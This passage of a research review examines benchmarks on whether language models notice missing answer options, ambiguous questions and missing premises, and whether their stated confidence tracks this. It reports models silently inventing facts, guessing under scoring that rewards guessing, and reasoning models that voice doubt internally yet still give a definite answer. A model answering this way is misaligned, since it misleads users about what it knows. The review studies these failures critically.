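Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made this substitution in 13,346 MMLU questions and in 950 questions from Spanish university-entrance exams that nobody had published. They recorded accuracy and no confidence. These are some of the results on MMLU in English:

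| Model | Original | "None of the others" correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% it would get by guessing. Ignorance alone can't explain that, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is rarely right. They also take the drops in accuracy as evidence that models rely more on memory than on reasoning. The smaller loss on the unpublished exams supports this: models lost 50% of their accuracy on average there, compared with 57% on MMLU.

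But a model that reasons well could still lose accuracy, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 35% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, without options and 73% with four options to choose from. If it had known 35% and guessed the rest, it would have scored 51%. Seeing the correct option evidently helped, and a none-of-the-others item leaves that option out.

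Another worry is that "none of the others" may not be the right answer even after it replaces the original one. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this substitution in 100 medical exam questions, had a clinician check each one, and kept only 68 for the test. Medical questions often ask for the most likely option or the best next step, so when the best option is removed, the second best takes its place. Studies that skip such a check may be marking some sensible answers wrong.

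On the 68 checked questions, with every model told to reason step by step, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the paper's text and table match these losses to the models differently. The limits of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a set of 74 questions instead of 68. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the large falls, but the smaller fall for DeepSeek-R1 amounts to only six questions. Bedi and colleagues didn't record the models' confidence either.

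In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) asked models for their confidence on MetaMedQA, their medical benchmark. Griot describes its construction in detail in *A Methodology for Developing and Integrating Large Language Models*. All 1,373 items have the extra options "None of the above", which is correct for 115 items, and "I don't know or cannot answer", which is correct for 162. Those 162 include questions that rely on a missing picture and 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist.

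Some alterations remove the correct answer more clearly than others. One question lists seven patients' breathing rates and asks for the mode, which was 32. Changing two of the 32s to 31 leaves no correct number among the options. In another question, the correct option, the HIV protein "gp120", becomes "gp240". A model that still picks this option may have read "gp240" as a misprint.

The researchers made each model choose a letter and then rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Nine of the twelve models nearly always chose 5, so their ratings could hardly track anything, including whether an answer was missing. GPT-4o did better, answering correctly 83% of the time when it chose 5 and 46% when it chose 3 or 4. But these figures pool all the items, so they don't show whether it was less confident on the 115 with a missing answer.

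Recall on those 115 items is also hard to interpret, because a model can raise it by choosing "None of the above" often. Yi-1.5-9B had the highest recall but was the least accurate model overall, and it chose "None of the above" on 38% of the whole benchmark.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reran the benchmark on two newer models. The last row of the table is calculated from the other three.

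| Items | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,373 | 73.3% | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| "None of the above" correct (115) | 46.1% | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| "I don't know" correct (162) | 3.7% | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| Ordinary answer correct (1,096) | 86% | 65% | 91% |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since superseded, was clearly better than GPT-4o at detecting that something was missing, but its accuracy on ordinary items was only 91%, compared with GPT-4o's 86%. Even so, the 277 special items, a fifth of the benchmark, accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's errors.

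Some of the improvement on "I don't know" items probably comes from the prompt. GPT-4.1 nano is much weaker than GPT-4o on ordinary items, yet it recognised seven times as many of these. The rerun also asked models whether they needed more information, which may have hinted that some items could not be answered. Griot had already found that GPT-4o's score on these items rose from 3.7% to 44.4% when the prompt mentioned that some questions might be impossible to answer. A similar warning about missing options raised recall of "None of the above" only from 46.1% to 53.9%, which was not statistically significant.

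The rerun recorded confidence as a percentage. GPT-5.5 averaged 91.2% confidence at 84.9% accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.062. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 79.7% confidence at 56.4% accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.276. The AUROC for using confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones was 0.82 for GPT-5.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.5's average confidence was still high on its wrong answers, so a reader could not safely rely on its confidence to identify them.

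### Does training a model to reason help?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, lost least in the none-of-the-others tests. But in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models did worse than others at abstaining. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, because the question rests on a false premise, lacks a necessary detail, has no known answer or has some other fault. They measured how often models abstained on these questions and did not study confidence.

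To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which such models are trained most. For the mathematics and science tests, they took ordinary problems and removed everything before the final question, and the models often invented the missing facts. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable problems but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

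Doubt often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

The size of the effect warrants some caution. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The researchers also cut off reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

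The findings from the two lines of work seem to conflict for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning version of a Llama model. It lost only a sixth of its MMLU accuracy in the test by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, where Llama 3 70B lost over 60%, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that it abstained less than the Llama model it was built from. Both results make sense if reasoning training makes a model better at finding the answer that earns credit, because "None of the others" can be that answer and "this question can't be answered" usually isn't.

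The two tests also differ on the effect of model size. The benchmark showed almost no benefit from size across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On additions with a warning, Góral and colleagues found that the same three models rejected both wrong sums 0%, 86% and 100% of the time. Rejecting two wrong sums takes only correct arithmetic and a tendency to object, and larger models may well have more of both, but noticing that a fluent question lacks a fact is a different skill.

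### What a list of options does to confidence

Wrong options can also affect calibration when the correct one is present. Chhikara asked nine models factual questions twice, once without options and once with the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, and had them state their confidence each time. The idea came from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

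| Model and test | Accuracy, no options | Accuracy, four options | Calibration error, no options | Calibration error, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

The improvements in calibration on SimpleQA come mostly from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout its range, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4o mini's average confidence was about 0.83 without answer options (0.085 accuracy + 0.750 calibration error) and about 0.79 with them (0.474 + 0.320). Higher accuracy therefore accounts for 39 points of the 43-point drop in calibration error, and lower confidence for the other 4.

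This matters for no-answer items, which lack the correct option that brought those 39 points. Options also made models decline far less often. GPT-4o failed to answer 7.9% of SimpleQA questions without options and 0.02% with them, while Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 33.3% to 1.8%. This is harmless when one of the options is right, but on no-answer items the model should decline.

The rise in GPT-4o's error on TriviaQA, which has much easier questions, illustrates that calibration depends on difficulty. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

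Stated confidence does drop when a model identifies a question as unanswerable. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private four-option questions and used them to test 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fifty of the questions are "unknowable", such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The models tended to state 25% confidence on these, which is correct for a pure guess, although many models answered more than 25% of them correctly.

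These items are similar to the question about Botswana's third president, in that they are clear and have one right answer that the model doesn't have. They don't test missing answers, since the kiosk's actual colour is on the list. They show that recent models can express a lack of knowledge as a number, which most of the 2024 models in MetaMedQA could not do.

The benchmark would need to change before it could cover questions with no correct option. It uses the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. When no option is correct, y is always 0 and the best confidence to state is zero. A model that states 25% scores 0.0625, even though 25% means "I don't know" on the benchmark's scale, which assumes that one of the four options is right.

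### Why a model would guess

One explanation for this guessing is that training and evaluation reward it over admitting ignorance, an argument Griot cites from Kalai and colleagues (2025). Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score (0.05) than abstaining (zero).

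Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, while "I don't know" still scores zero. This is the adjustable scoring rule from the previous section with every score divided by 1 − t. As before, answering raises the expected score only when the answer's probability p of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

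Some evidence supports the incentive account. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the published intermediate versions of Tülu 3 and found that abstention got worse in the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. But incentives can't explain every error, because GPT-5 still chose some wrong options when Kim and Jung told it about the penalty. In those cases it may have failed to detect that the correct answer was missing.

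On a no-answer item, p is zero for every option, so a model that knows this should abstain at any threshold above zero. Under ordinary grading it would lose nothing by picking an option anyway. The harder case is a model that isn't sure whether the item is faulty. Let q be the probability that the item has a correct option, and r the probability that the model's favourite is correct if there is one. Then

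$$p = q\,r,$$

and the model should answer only if qr is above t.

Normalised option probabilities estimate r but leave out q. In the president example, the 0.80 assigned to Obama after Washington is removed is a value of r. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that treats q as 1 will answer Obama and lose 3 points. A model that sets q at 0.5 gets p = 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 and abstains. Answering is justified only if q is above 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94.

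A penalty for errors therefore doesn't teach a model to spot missing answers if every training item has a correct option, because q is then always 1 and the model can ignore it. The developer also has to include faulty items. Items with a "none of the others" option teach the model to spot missing answers without a penalty, because picking that option has a probability 1 − q of being right and earns a full point. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.80, its expected score under ordinary grading is 0.50, compared with 0.40 for Obama. A model trained on such items may still pick Obama when that option isn't listed.

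## Rewording questions to add or remove ambiguity

An open question has no list of options to alter, so researchers have to change the question itself to make it ambiguous, usually by removing a detail that the answer depends on. They can also make an ambiguous question clear by adding the missing detail.

### One question in three versions

Goloburda and colleagues built 539 matched triplets of questions. Each triplet has one question with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacks necessary context. In the triplet below, about the English Civil War, the second question comes from their paper and the other two are made up in the same style.

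| Version | Question | Response marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Which faction in the English Civil War fought for Charles I? | the Royalists |
| Several valid answers | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | the Royalists or the Parliamentarians |
| Underspecified | Which faction fought for the king in that civil war? | asking which war, or declining to answer |

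The researchers started from questions with a list of valid answers, such as one asking for both factions. They picked one answer at random and had GPT-5 rewrite the question so that only that answer fitted. GPT-5 also rewrote the original question to ask for any one of the valid answers. To make the underspecified version, it removed a key detail from the single-answer question, typically by replacing a name with a vague phrase, so those two versions differ mainly in that detail.

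Graduate students checked every question and edited or rejected the bad ones. GPT-5 was much worse at creating ambiguity than at removing it. The students edited or rejected 41% of its underspecified questions, compared with 16% of its single-answer ones. When the instructions gave GPT-5 more freedom, it often cut so much that only something like "Who said that?" remained.

A question with a vague phrase can still be answerable. One example in the instructions to GPT-5 is a question about the first club to have won "all three of those tournaments" run by UEFA. UEFA had three main club tournaments at the time, so a football fan could work out which ones are meant. The scoring would count the fan's answer, Juventus, as an error.

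The researchers tested three open-weight models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, single answer | 68.6% | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| Correct, several valid answers | 76.3% | 76.6% | 70.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined, underspecified | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The prompt partly explains the last row, because it required the models to "provide only the answer" in one short sentence. A model that asked which war the user meant would have broken that instruction. The models didn't override it, but they may ask for clarification more often in ordinary conversation.

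### Which confidence measures held up

Goloburda and colleagues then tested 20 ways of measuring confidence. For each, they discarded the least confident answers first and tracked how the accuracy of the remaining answers rose. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares this rise with the best possible one:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{measure}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

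Each A is the area under the accuracy curve, up to the point where 75% of the answers have been removed. A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1 and a random one has a PRR of 0. The table gives the PRR of four measures for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in that order.

| Measure | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and underspecified, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (average uncertainty about the next token) | 0.57 / 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.42 |
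| Number of different meanings among sampled answers | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.38 |
| Token entropy times disagreement among samples | 0.55 / 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.43 / 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.46 / 0.56 |

Token entropy performed fairly well when several answers were valid, but worse on the mixed set, which included underspecified questions. Stated confidence showed the opposite pattern for Gemma and Qwen. On the mixed set, it was the best of the 20 measures for Qwen and the second best for Gemma. The researchers suggest that stated confidence detects ambiguity better in larger models, but three models from three families are too few to show this.

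A positive score on the mixed set doesn't prove that confidence fell when the context was removed. Gemma answered all 539 underspecified questions, and all of those answers counted as wrong. Suppose the missing context had no effect on a confidence measure, so that its scores had the same distribution on underspecified questions as on single-answer ones. If the measure separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 on the single-answer questions, its AUROC on the mixed set would still be about 0.64, well above chance. A more direct test would compare confidence on the first and third questions of each triplet.

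### How much does confidence change under a paraphrase?

Even a direct comparison needs paraphrases as a control. Suppose a model is 80% confident on "Who was the first president of the United States?" and 72% confident on "Who was the first president?" If its confidence ranges from 70% to 90% across ten paraphrases of the full question, the 8-point drop is probably noise. If it ranges only from 79% to 81%, omitting the country has lowered the model's confidence, though not by much.

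Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much confidence changes for good and bad reasons, using nine models and four sets of factual questions. They kept the questions fixed to avoid introducing ambiguity, and reworded the instructions around them. Their robustness score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i,$$

where SD<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of the confidence in the answer to question i across the different wordings. They also sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Stability is the same formula applied to differently worded answers with the same meaning. For sensitivity, let B<sub>i</sub> be the average confidence gap between answers in the largest and smallest groups, and W<sub>i</sub> the average gap within the largest group. Sensitivity is then

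$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |B_i - W_i|.$$

The table shows averages over the nine models. Its first two columns are one minus robustness and one minus stability, so that lower is better.

| Confidence measure | Change when instructions are reworded | Change when the answer is reworded | Sensitivity to a different answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.729 |
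| Token probability, rescaled to fit accuracy | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.766 |
| Stated confidence | 0.096 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.629 |
| P(True) | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.229 | 0.774 |
| Separate trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.754 |
| Random numbers | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.489 |

Stated confidence depended more on how the researchers asked for it than on which answer was being rated. GPT-4o correctly named the frog in the children's series *Hector's House* as Kiki, but its stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven ways of asking for it. On a biology question, it stated 0.90 confidence in the correct answer, "ovary", and 0.95 in an incorrect one, "Fallopian tube". P(True) was 1.00 for "ovary" and 0.00 for "Fallopian tube". Stated confidence was steadier when only the instruction for answering the question changed, with an average deviation of 0.032. An ambiguity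 experiment should therefore always ask for confidence in the same words.

The sensitivity score is flawed because it uses absolute values, so any change in confidence raises it, including noise and changes in the wrong direction. As a result, random numbers score higher than three of the real measures. Rescaling token probabilities to a narrower range also makes them look both more robust and less sensitive, without adding any information. A more useful test is how much a measure responds to meaning compared with wording. By that standard, the trained classifier does well despite its low sensitivity.

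A single paraphrase is a weak control. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 paraphrases of each question to separate errors that some rewording corrects from errors that persist under every rewording. With few paraphrases, they misclassified many correctable errors as persistent, and the labels became fairly stable only at about ten. Measuring confidence may require a different number, but adding ten paraphrases of each single-answer question to the triplets would be sensible.

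### Questions that were ambiguous to begin with

AmbigQA avoids artificial vagueness by using questions that people typed into Google. Annotators marked more than half of the questions as ambiguous and rewrote each one as several specific questions, each with its own answer. For example, one rewrite of "Where does the new fallout game take place?" specifies *Fallout 76* and has the answer Appalachia.

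Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, used this dataset for an early test of confidence under ambiguity. They split a model's uncertainty into two steps, working out what the question q means and then answering it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

Here d is one possible reading of the question and a is an answer. The researchers prompted Google's PaLM model to write down a reading of an ambiguous question before answering it. One measure of confidence was the likelihood of the text the model wrote. Another was how many of ten sampled responses gave the same answer as the model's most likely response, regardless of the reading that led to it. The table shows the AUROC for each measure, which is how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

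| Model and questions | Likelihood | Repetition among samples |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, clear questions | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.821 |
| Instruction-tuned PaLM, clear questions | 0.833 | 0.797 |
| Instruction-tuned PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.698 | 0.794 |

Repetition was clearly better on ambiguous questions and slightly worse on clear ones. Some of its advantage may come from the format, because the likelihood on AmbigQA also depends on the length and wording of the reading, as Cole and colleagues acknowledge.

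The test counted an answer as right if it fitted any of the annotated readings, so a model that always picked the same reading and answered it correctly would deserve high confidence, even if the user had meant something else. The best of the researchers' measures correctly predicted whether a question was ambiguous 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous". Tomov and colleagues later reported that existing uncertainty measures fell close to random performance on ambiguous questions.

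Cole and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is hard to predict because nearly every question is somewhat ambiguous. "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" looks clear, but the answer depends on when someone asks it. If annotators disagree about such cases, no detector can match all of their labels.

Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, trained an ambiguity detector on the spread of a model's sampled answers. They gave the model a question with a relevant passage, asked it to list every plausible answer, and repeated this several times. For "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?", the passage mentions both Simon & Garfunkel and a 2016 Eurovision singer, Dami Im. If both names keep appearing, the question is probably ambiguous, but if many names appear once each,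 the model is more likely to be making mistakes.

Entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread, is high in both cases. The researchers therefore recalculated it after dropping rare answers, using several cut-offs, and fed the results to a random forest. They needed only six labelled examples, which they reshuffled into many prompts to produce training data. The table shows accuracy with Llama 2 70B.

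| Method | ASQA (based on AmbigQA) | PACIFIC (finance) | ABG-COQA (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the question is ambiguous | 48.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Repetition among samples | 51.6% | 54.6% | 51.6% |
| Best simple rule | 61.6% | 59.9% | 62.0% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% |

The 70.8% is the best of the three results. On the other two datasets, the forest beat the best simple rule by at most three points, which is about as much as results varied between runs. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the full training sets did better on all three datasets, scoring 73% to 75% without using the language model's answers.

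### Adding the missing detail

If a question is ambiguous, different clarifications should lead to different answers. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a measurement. A model writes several clarifications of a question, and each is appended to the question in turn. The model then answers every clarified version, and its total uncertainty splits into two parts:

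$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{due to ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]}_{\text{left after clarification}}$$

Y is the answer, x is the question, and C is the clarification. H is entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits its answers evenly between two.

Suppose "Who was the first president?" is equally likely to mean the president of the United States or of Kenya. A model always answers Washington for the United States, but splits its answers for Kenya evenly between Kenyatta and his successor, Daniel arap Moi. The pooled answers are 50% Washington, 25% Kenyatta and 25% Moi, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. After clarification, the average entropy is 0.5 bits, which comes from the model's uncertainty about Kenya. The 1-bit difference is due to the ambiguity. A clear question needs no clarification, so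 its difference should be close to zero.

The second part measures missing knowledge only if the question's ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, which Hou and colleagues state as an assumption. This assumption fails for a request to name any desert animal, which is clear but has many valid answers. The method also misses readings that the model's clarifications leave out, and far-fetched clarifications can make a clear question look ambiguous.

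ShaQ, the method introduced in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, also estimates which phrases cause the ambiguity. One of the paper's examples describes a man in a suit who enters a bank, and asks whether he meant to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. ShaQ gives each of n ambiguous phrases a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players:

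$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n - |A| - 1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A)$$

N is the set of all the phrases, and A is a set of phrases already clarified. The formula measures how much clarifying phrase k reduces the entropy, averaged over every possible order of clarifying the phrases.

If the four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, the initial entropy is 0.81 bits. Clarifying who the man is reduces the entropy to 0.50 on average if done first, a gain of 0.31, and from 0.50 to 0 if done second, a gain of 0.50. The man's Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.41. The bank's is the same by symmetry, and the two values add up to the initial 0.81. Counting only the gain from clarifying each phrase last would give a sum of 1.00, which is more than the initial entropy.

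The paper's reason for this approach is that the reading of one phrase depends on the readings of others. For example, a bank robber is unlikely to be at a riverbank. But ShaQ generates the readings of each phrase independently, so it can still give the robber on the riverbank as much weight as any other combination.

The researchers tested ShaQ on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. In a made-up example, "Maria had won" follows from "Anna told Maria that she had won" only if "she" means Maria. The AUROC here measures how well each method's score separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

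| Dataset and model | Clarification ensembling | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.648 |
| AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.507 | 0.720 |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.765 |

ShaQ performs much better on AmbiEnt, but the two methods perform almost equally well on AmbigQA. With GPT-4, clarification ensembling did no better on AmbigQA than counting repeated answers, which scored 0.609.

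Neither method tests whether a model's ordinary confidence tracks ambiguity, because both pool the answers to clarified versions of the question. A model that always answers "Washington" to "Who was the first president?" has zero entropy on that question, but its answers to the clarified versions still reveal the ambiguity.

A smaller experiment in the ShaQ paper compared original questions with clarified ones. It used AmbigQA questions with high ambiguity scores and had a language model, playing the user, rewrite each one with feedback from ShaQ. The entropy of the answers fell from about 0.375 to 0.337 with this feedback, but rose to 0.439 with feedback from clarification ensembling. Adding detail made the answers converge only slightly at best, perhaps because the model had often already settled on one reading.

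### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model might judge a question to be ambiguous and still answer it as if it were clear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. They asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous. The models also judged 2,460 specific rewrites of the ambiguous questions. The table shows results for six of the models without retrieved text.

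| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: their rewrites | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 65.4% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 37.1% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
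| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.5% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 69.7% | 49.4% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Each of the ten models asked clarifying questions about between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so ambiguity had little to do with when it asked.

The models were weak at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. With both kinds of question weighted equally, no model judged more than about 62% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, GPT-4.1's judgements separated the two kinds better than its requests for clarification did. It called ambiguous questions ambiguous 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, but it asked for clarification only 0.3 points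 more often.

As with the triplets, the researchers told the models to answer the question directly, which discourages asking for clarification. An additional run, labelled "refuse if ambiguous", suggests that this instruction isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's accuracy on ambiguous questions was 53.6% in that run and 53.4% in the ordinary one. If the label describes what the models were told, GPT-4o can't have refused many of the questions it would otherwise have got right. The table for that run lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 instead of the 3.5 versions, so it is unclear which Claude models the study used, though all of them are well behind the current ones.

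Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask clarifying questions even less often. It also lowered the rate at which GPT-4o called questions ambiguous, from 80% to 62% for ambiguous questions and from 62% to 36% for clear ones. Su and Cardie infer that models treat the presence of a passage as a sign that the question is answerable, instead of checking whether the passage supports several readings.

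### Mathematics problems with a missing premise

Mathematics allows a cleaner version of this test, because one can often prove that a problem no longer has a unique answer. For example, "A baker sells 12 loaves at £3 each. How much does she earn?" has no unique answer without the price. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes such a problem as a question whose remaining premises no longer determine one solution. The researchers made 582 of these from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 58 from the harder MATH benchmark.

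The reasoning models wrote long, repetitive chains of reasoning, often without ever identifying the missing premise, whereas an ideal solver would notice the gap and stop. This adds to Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models tend to invent missing facts. It also means a long chain of reasoning is not a reliable sign that a model has recognised the problem as unsolvable.

A model can respond well by asking for the missing fact or by giving an answer that depends on it. For example, "The baker earns 12p pounds if each loaf costs p pounds" completely answers the question as written. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) therefore sorts responses into five types, shown here with made-up replies.

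| Response | Reply to the baker problem without a price |
|---|---|
| Silent invention | She earns £36. |
| Stated assumption | Assuming that a loaf costs £3, she earns £36. |
| Abstention | There is not enough information. |
| Conditional answer | She earns 12 times the price of a loaf. |
| Request | What does a loaf cost? |

The paper's benchmark has 274 human-checked problems with six kinds of alteration. It ranks conditional answers and requests for more information above a plain refusal, and penalises unsupported definite answers. It measures only the model's final reply, not its confidence. The same scale would suit the triplets, where a reply such as "If you mean the English Civil War, the Royalists" deserves more credit than an unqualified answer.

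Training a model on questions with missing premises doesn't have to make it worse at ordinary problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes two reasoning models, one from the Qwen3 family and one from DeepSeek, that were trained on such questions with reinforcement learning. Both were tested on Omni-Math, a set of hard but answerable problems. After training, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for Qwen3 and from 76.7% to 77.8% for DeepSeek. These gains are too small to show that the training improved the models' mathematics, but there is no sign of harm. A smaller share of their reasoning was also unproductive hesitation.

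## Why one uncertainty score cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance

When people legitimately disagree about an answer, a good model's confidence should reflect the disagreement, but an ordinary calibration test penalises the model for this. Baan, Aziz and colleagues explain why in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). If 60% of people choose one label and 40% choose another on each of 100 items, a model that matches this split gives the first label a confidence of 0.60. The usual test treats the majority's label as the correct answer, so the model counts as right on all 100 items. With confidence at 0.60 and accuracy at 1.00, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. An ECE of zero would require a confidence of 1.00 in the majority's label, even though 40% of people chose the other one.

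The researchers demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, which has 100 human votes on each of its 4,645 items. Most of the items ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rest come from aNLI, one of the benchmarks that Shen and Kejriwal altered. On one part of ChaosNLI, an imaginary perfect model that reported the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The perfect model always picks the majority label, which counts as correct, so an ECE of 0.25 means that this label won 75% of the votes on average.

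Testing confidence on such items therefore requires a reference distribution, which gives the true share of each valid answer. Baan and colleagues compare the model's probabilities with people's votes on each item using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a model gives two labels 0.90 and 0.10 where people split 0.60 to 0.40, the distance is 0.30. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

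The paper's title is slightly too strong, because calibration still makes sense when measured against the vote of a randomly chosen person. When the perfect model gives a confidence of 0.60, its answer then matches 60% of votes. But this measure can still miss a failure to track ambiguity. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on half of the items and agree unanimously on the other half. A model that gives the majority label 0.80 every time is perfectly calibrated against random votes, although its confidence doesn't respond to disagreement. Only a comparison item by item, or between groups of items with different amounts of disagreement, reveals this failure.

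### Human votes as the reference

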